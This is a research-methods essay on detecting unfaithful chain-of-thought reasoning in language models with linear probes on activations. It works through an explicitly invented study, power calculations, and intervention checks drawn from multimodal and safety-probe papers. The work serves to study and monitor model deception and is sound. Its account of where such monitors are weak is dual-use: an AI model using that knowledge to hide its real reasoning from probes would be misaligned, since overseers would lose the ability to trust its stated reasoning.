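|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, all texts | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Question-only probe | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Control task (labels shuffled within right and wrong answers) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Probe, right answers only | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
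| Probe, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Centroid distance | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Whitened, cross-validated distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The centroid distance grows almost sevenfold, but the activations also grow fivefold in length, so most of that increase is uninformative. The whitened distance rises along with the probe's score, matching the first pattern in the previous table.

The probe scores 0.14 higher in the late layers than in the early layers (95% interval 0.08 to 0.20) and 0.09 higher than in the middle layers (0.03 to 0.15). Both differences pass. In the late layers, the probe beats the text-only classifier by 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15), which also passes. In the early and middle layers, it is no better than the classifier.

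The control task score rises by 0.06 from early to late layers, because correctness becomes easier to read with depth. Subtracting this leaves 0.08 of the probe's 0.14 rise. Among right answers, where correctness can't help the probe, the late layers score 0.16 higher than the early ones (0.07 to 0.25) and 0.12 higher than the middle ones (0.03 to 0.21). Among wrong answers, the late layers score 0.04 higher than the early ones (−0.06 to 0.14). This interval includes both zero and a difference almost as large as the one among right answers, so it is unclear whether the late layers do better on wrong answers, or whether the two groups differ.

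For the transfer test, the researcher applies the same probes to 300 more texts, half of them hint-induced flips. In the late layers the AUROC is 0.58 (0.52 to 0.64), so some of the signal carries over. The late-minus-early difference is 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12), so it is undetermined whether the probes transfer better in the late layers than in the early ones.

At least when the answer is right, linear probes on this model detect human-labelled unfaithfulness better than the text-only classifier does, and they work better in late layers than in earlier ones. The data don't show whether the same is true for wrong answers, or whether hint-induced unfaithfulness also becomes easier to detect in late layers.

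### The sample needed to detect a gap of 0.05

The invented study had clear results because its differences were large. To plan for a late-minus-early gap of $\delta$, a researcher can use an approximation for the variance of an AUROC that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. With two classes of equal size, the number of texts needed in each class is about

$$n = \frac{2V(1-\rho)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \frac{A}{2-A} + \frac{2A^2}{1+A} - 2A^2$$

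Here $A$ is the average of the two AUROCs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of the early and late estimates, which come from the same texts. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.70, $A$ is 0.675 and $V$ is 0.142. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $n$ is about 447, or about 890 texts in total.

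Two texts about the same question provide less information than two independent texts. If each question has two texts and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1.2 times as many texts.

| Correlation between early and late estimates | Total texts, one per question | Total texts, two per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,790 | 2,140 |
| 0.5 | 890 | 1,070 |
| 0.8 | 360 | 430 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation, so a researcher should estimate the correlation from a small pilot, using the same bootstrap over questions. If it is 0.5, a test on the 400 invented texts could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more. These totals are lower limits because the formula treats the probes as fixed, and retraining them on other texts would add variance. Each correctness group needs its own sample of this size, which roughly doubles the total for step 6.

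Too few human labels exist for this. Angdembay and colleagues believe that FaithCoT-Bench is the only collection with expert faithfulness labels for individual texts, and it has 221 unfaithful texts from the two open models they probed. At a correlation of 0.5, a study of one model would need about 450. Labels based on hint-induced flips are easier to produce in quantity, but they may not measure the same thing as the expert labels.

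### The four checks in a study of multimodal models

The invented study stops before step 8 because it makes no claim that the model uses the signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on that step in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They tested whether models trained on both images and text rely on visual representations when they reason about text alone. For each of ten model configurations, they removed the direction between the average text and image representations while the model solved text-only tasks. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on puzzles about following directions and raised it by 5.6 points on Boolean expressions.

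An appendix refers to a protocol of four causal checks, but the main text lists three and adds two supporting analyses:

| Check | Condition | Counterpart in the combined test |
|---|---|---|
| Task selectivity | Removal harms spatial tasks more than symbolic ones | Controls for rival signals, applied to behaviour |
| Direction specificity | Removal does more than removing random directions | Random directions in step 8 |
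| Layer localization | The effect peaks in a small range of layers | Late-minus-early difference, for the effect instead of the probe |
| Gradedness (supporting) | Tasks with more spatial content suffer more | None |
| Bidirectional control (supporting) | Amplifying or restoring the direction reduces the harm | None |

Zhang and colleagues don't say which supporting analysis is the fourth check, and the choice affects which models pass. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction did far more harm than removing any of 100 random ones, but the harm did not increase with the spatial content of the tasks, so the model would fail if that were the fourth check. Bidirectional control is a weak alternative. In Chameleon-7B, putting the removed component back one layer later recovered 8.0 points, but random directions recovered 6.8 on average. Writing down the conditions beforehand, as in step 1, would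 settle which checks count.

The two protocols test different claims. Their protocol sets no requirements for labels, held-out probes or text baselines, because a direction can affect behaviour without being a good readout. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strong causal effect identified which of two tasks the model was doing with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The combined test, up to step 7, can't show that a model uses the information it encodes. In Chameleon-7B, a full probe distinguished the same two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers, probably because their vocabularies differ, but the effect of removal was concentrated in the early layers.

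Their results also limit what we can conclude from a failed intervention. In Chameleon-30B, removing the text–image direction had no effect in 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Zhang and colleagues then re-estimated the direction from real images that had passed through the model's own image-processing steps. Removing the new direction from layers 12 to 23 lowered accuracy on the spatial puzzles by 33.6 points but barely changed accuracy on Boolean expressions. The last row of the table of patterns therefore applies only to the direction the researcher tried.

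The evidence for step 8 is much weaker for faithfulness. When Angdembay and colleagues steered Llama along their probe's direction for unfaithfulness on 51 texts, 22% of answers flipped at the highest strength, compared with 8% for a random direction. Steering the other way flipped 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. This wouldn't satisfy the direction-specificity check because they tested only one random direction, and they present the result only as weak causal evidence.

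### Whether so many controls make every claim fail

Requiring several tests to pass makes it easy to miss a true effect. If a claim is true and a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting its effect, all five will pass only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% brings this to 77%, but takes about 1.65 times as many texts. When every test has to pass, though, the researcher doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because a false claim still has to pass the control that would expose it.

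Some controls remove the property along with the confound. After their probe reached 100% accuracy, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove everything in the activations that the benchmark, number of options and response length could predict. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. But the benchmark and the type of reasoning were the same label by design, so the regression would have removed the signal even if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Their steering result is better evidence, though still weak. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the one meant to change the type of reasoning.

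If every unfaithful text in a faithfulness study came from a prompt with a hint and every faithful one from a prompt without, removing whatever the prompt type predicts would remove faithfulness too. Collecting both kinds of text from each kind of prompt avoids this. A researcher can check a control by planting a signal that follows the real labels and seeing whether the control erases it.

A well-designed control can support a claim as well as undermine it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) trained probes on how a vision-language model represents the safety of a request. On pairs of examples that share an image, a probe with access only to the text did as well as one with access to both, so the text alone provided a shortcut. On groups of four examples balanced so that neither the image nor the text alone could give more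 than 50% accuracy, the probe with both scored far above 50%, which supports the claim that the representation depends on the two together.

The better reply to the objection is to match the controls to the strength of the claim. A study that fails or skips the tests for a strong claim can still support a weaker one.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can flag texts with this label | Split by question; selection-corrected test | Supported |
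| The activations make more readable than the text baseline does | The same, plus the baselines | Supported in late layers |
| The label is more decodable in late layers than before | The same, plus the late-minus-early and late-minus-middle differences | Supported overall |
| Late layers encode faithfulness | All of the above, within right and wrong answers and on a second type of label | Undetermined |
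| The model uses the signal | Interventions, with random directions and a check that they work | Not tested |

The grades don't have to be met in order, since a model could use a signal that isn't late, and someone who only wants a detector can stop at the first row. A paper should report whether it found a failure or an undetermined result. In the invented study, about 1,100 texts with wrong answers might have been enough to turn the undetermined result into a failure or a pass.
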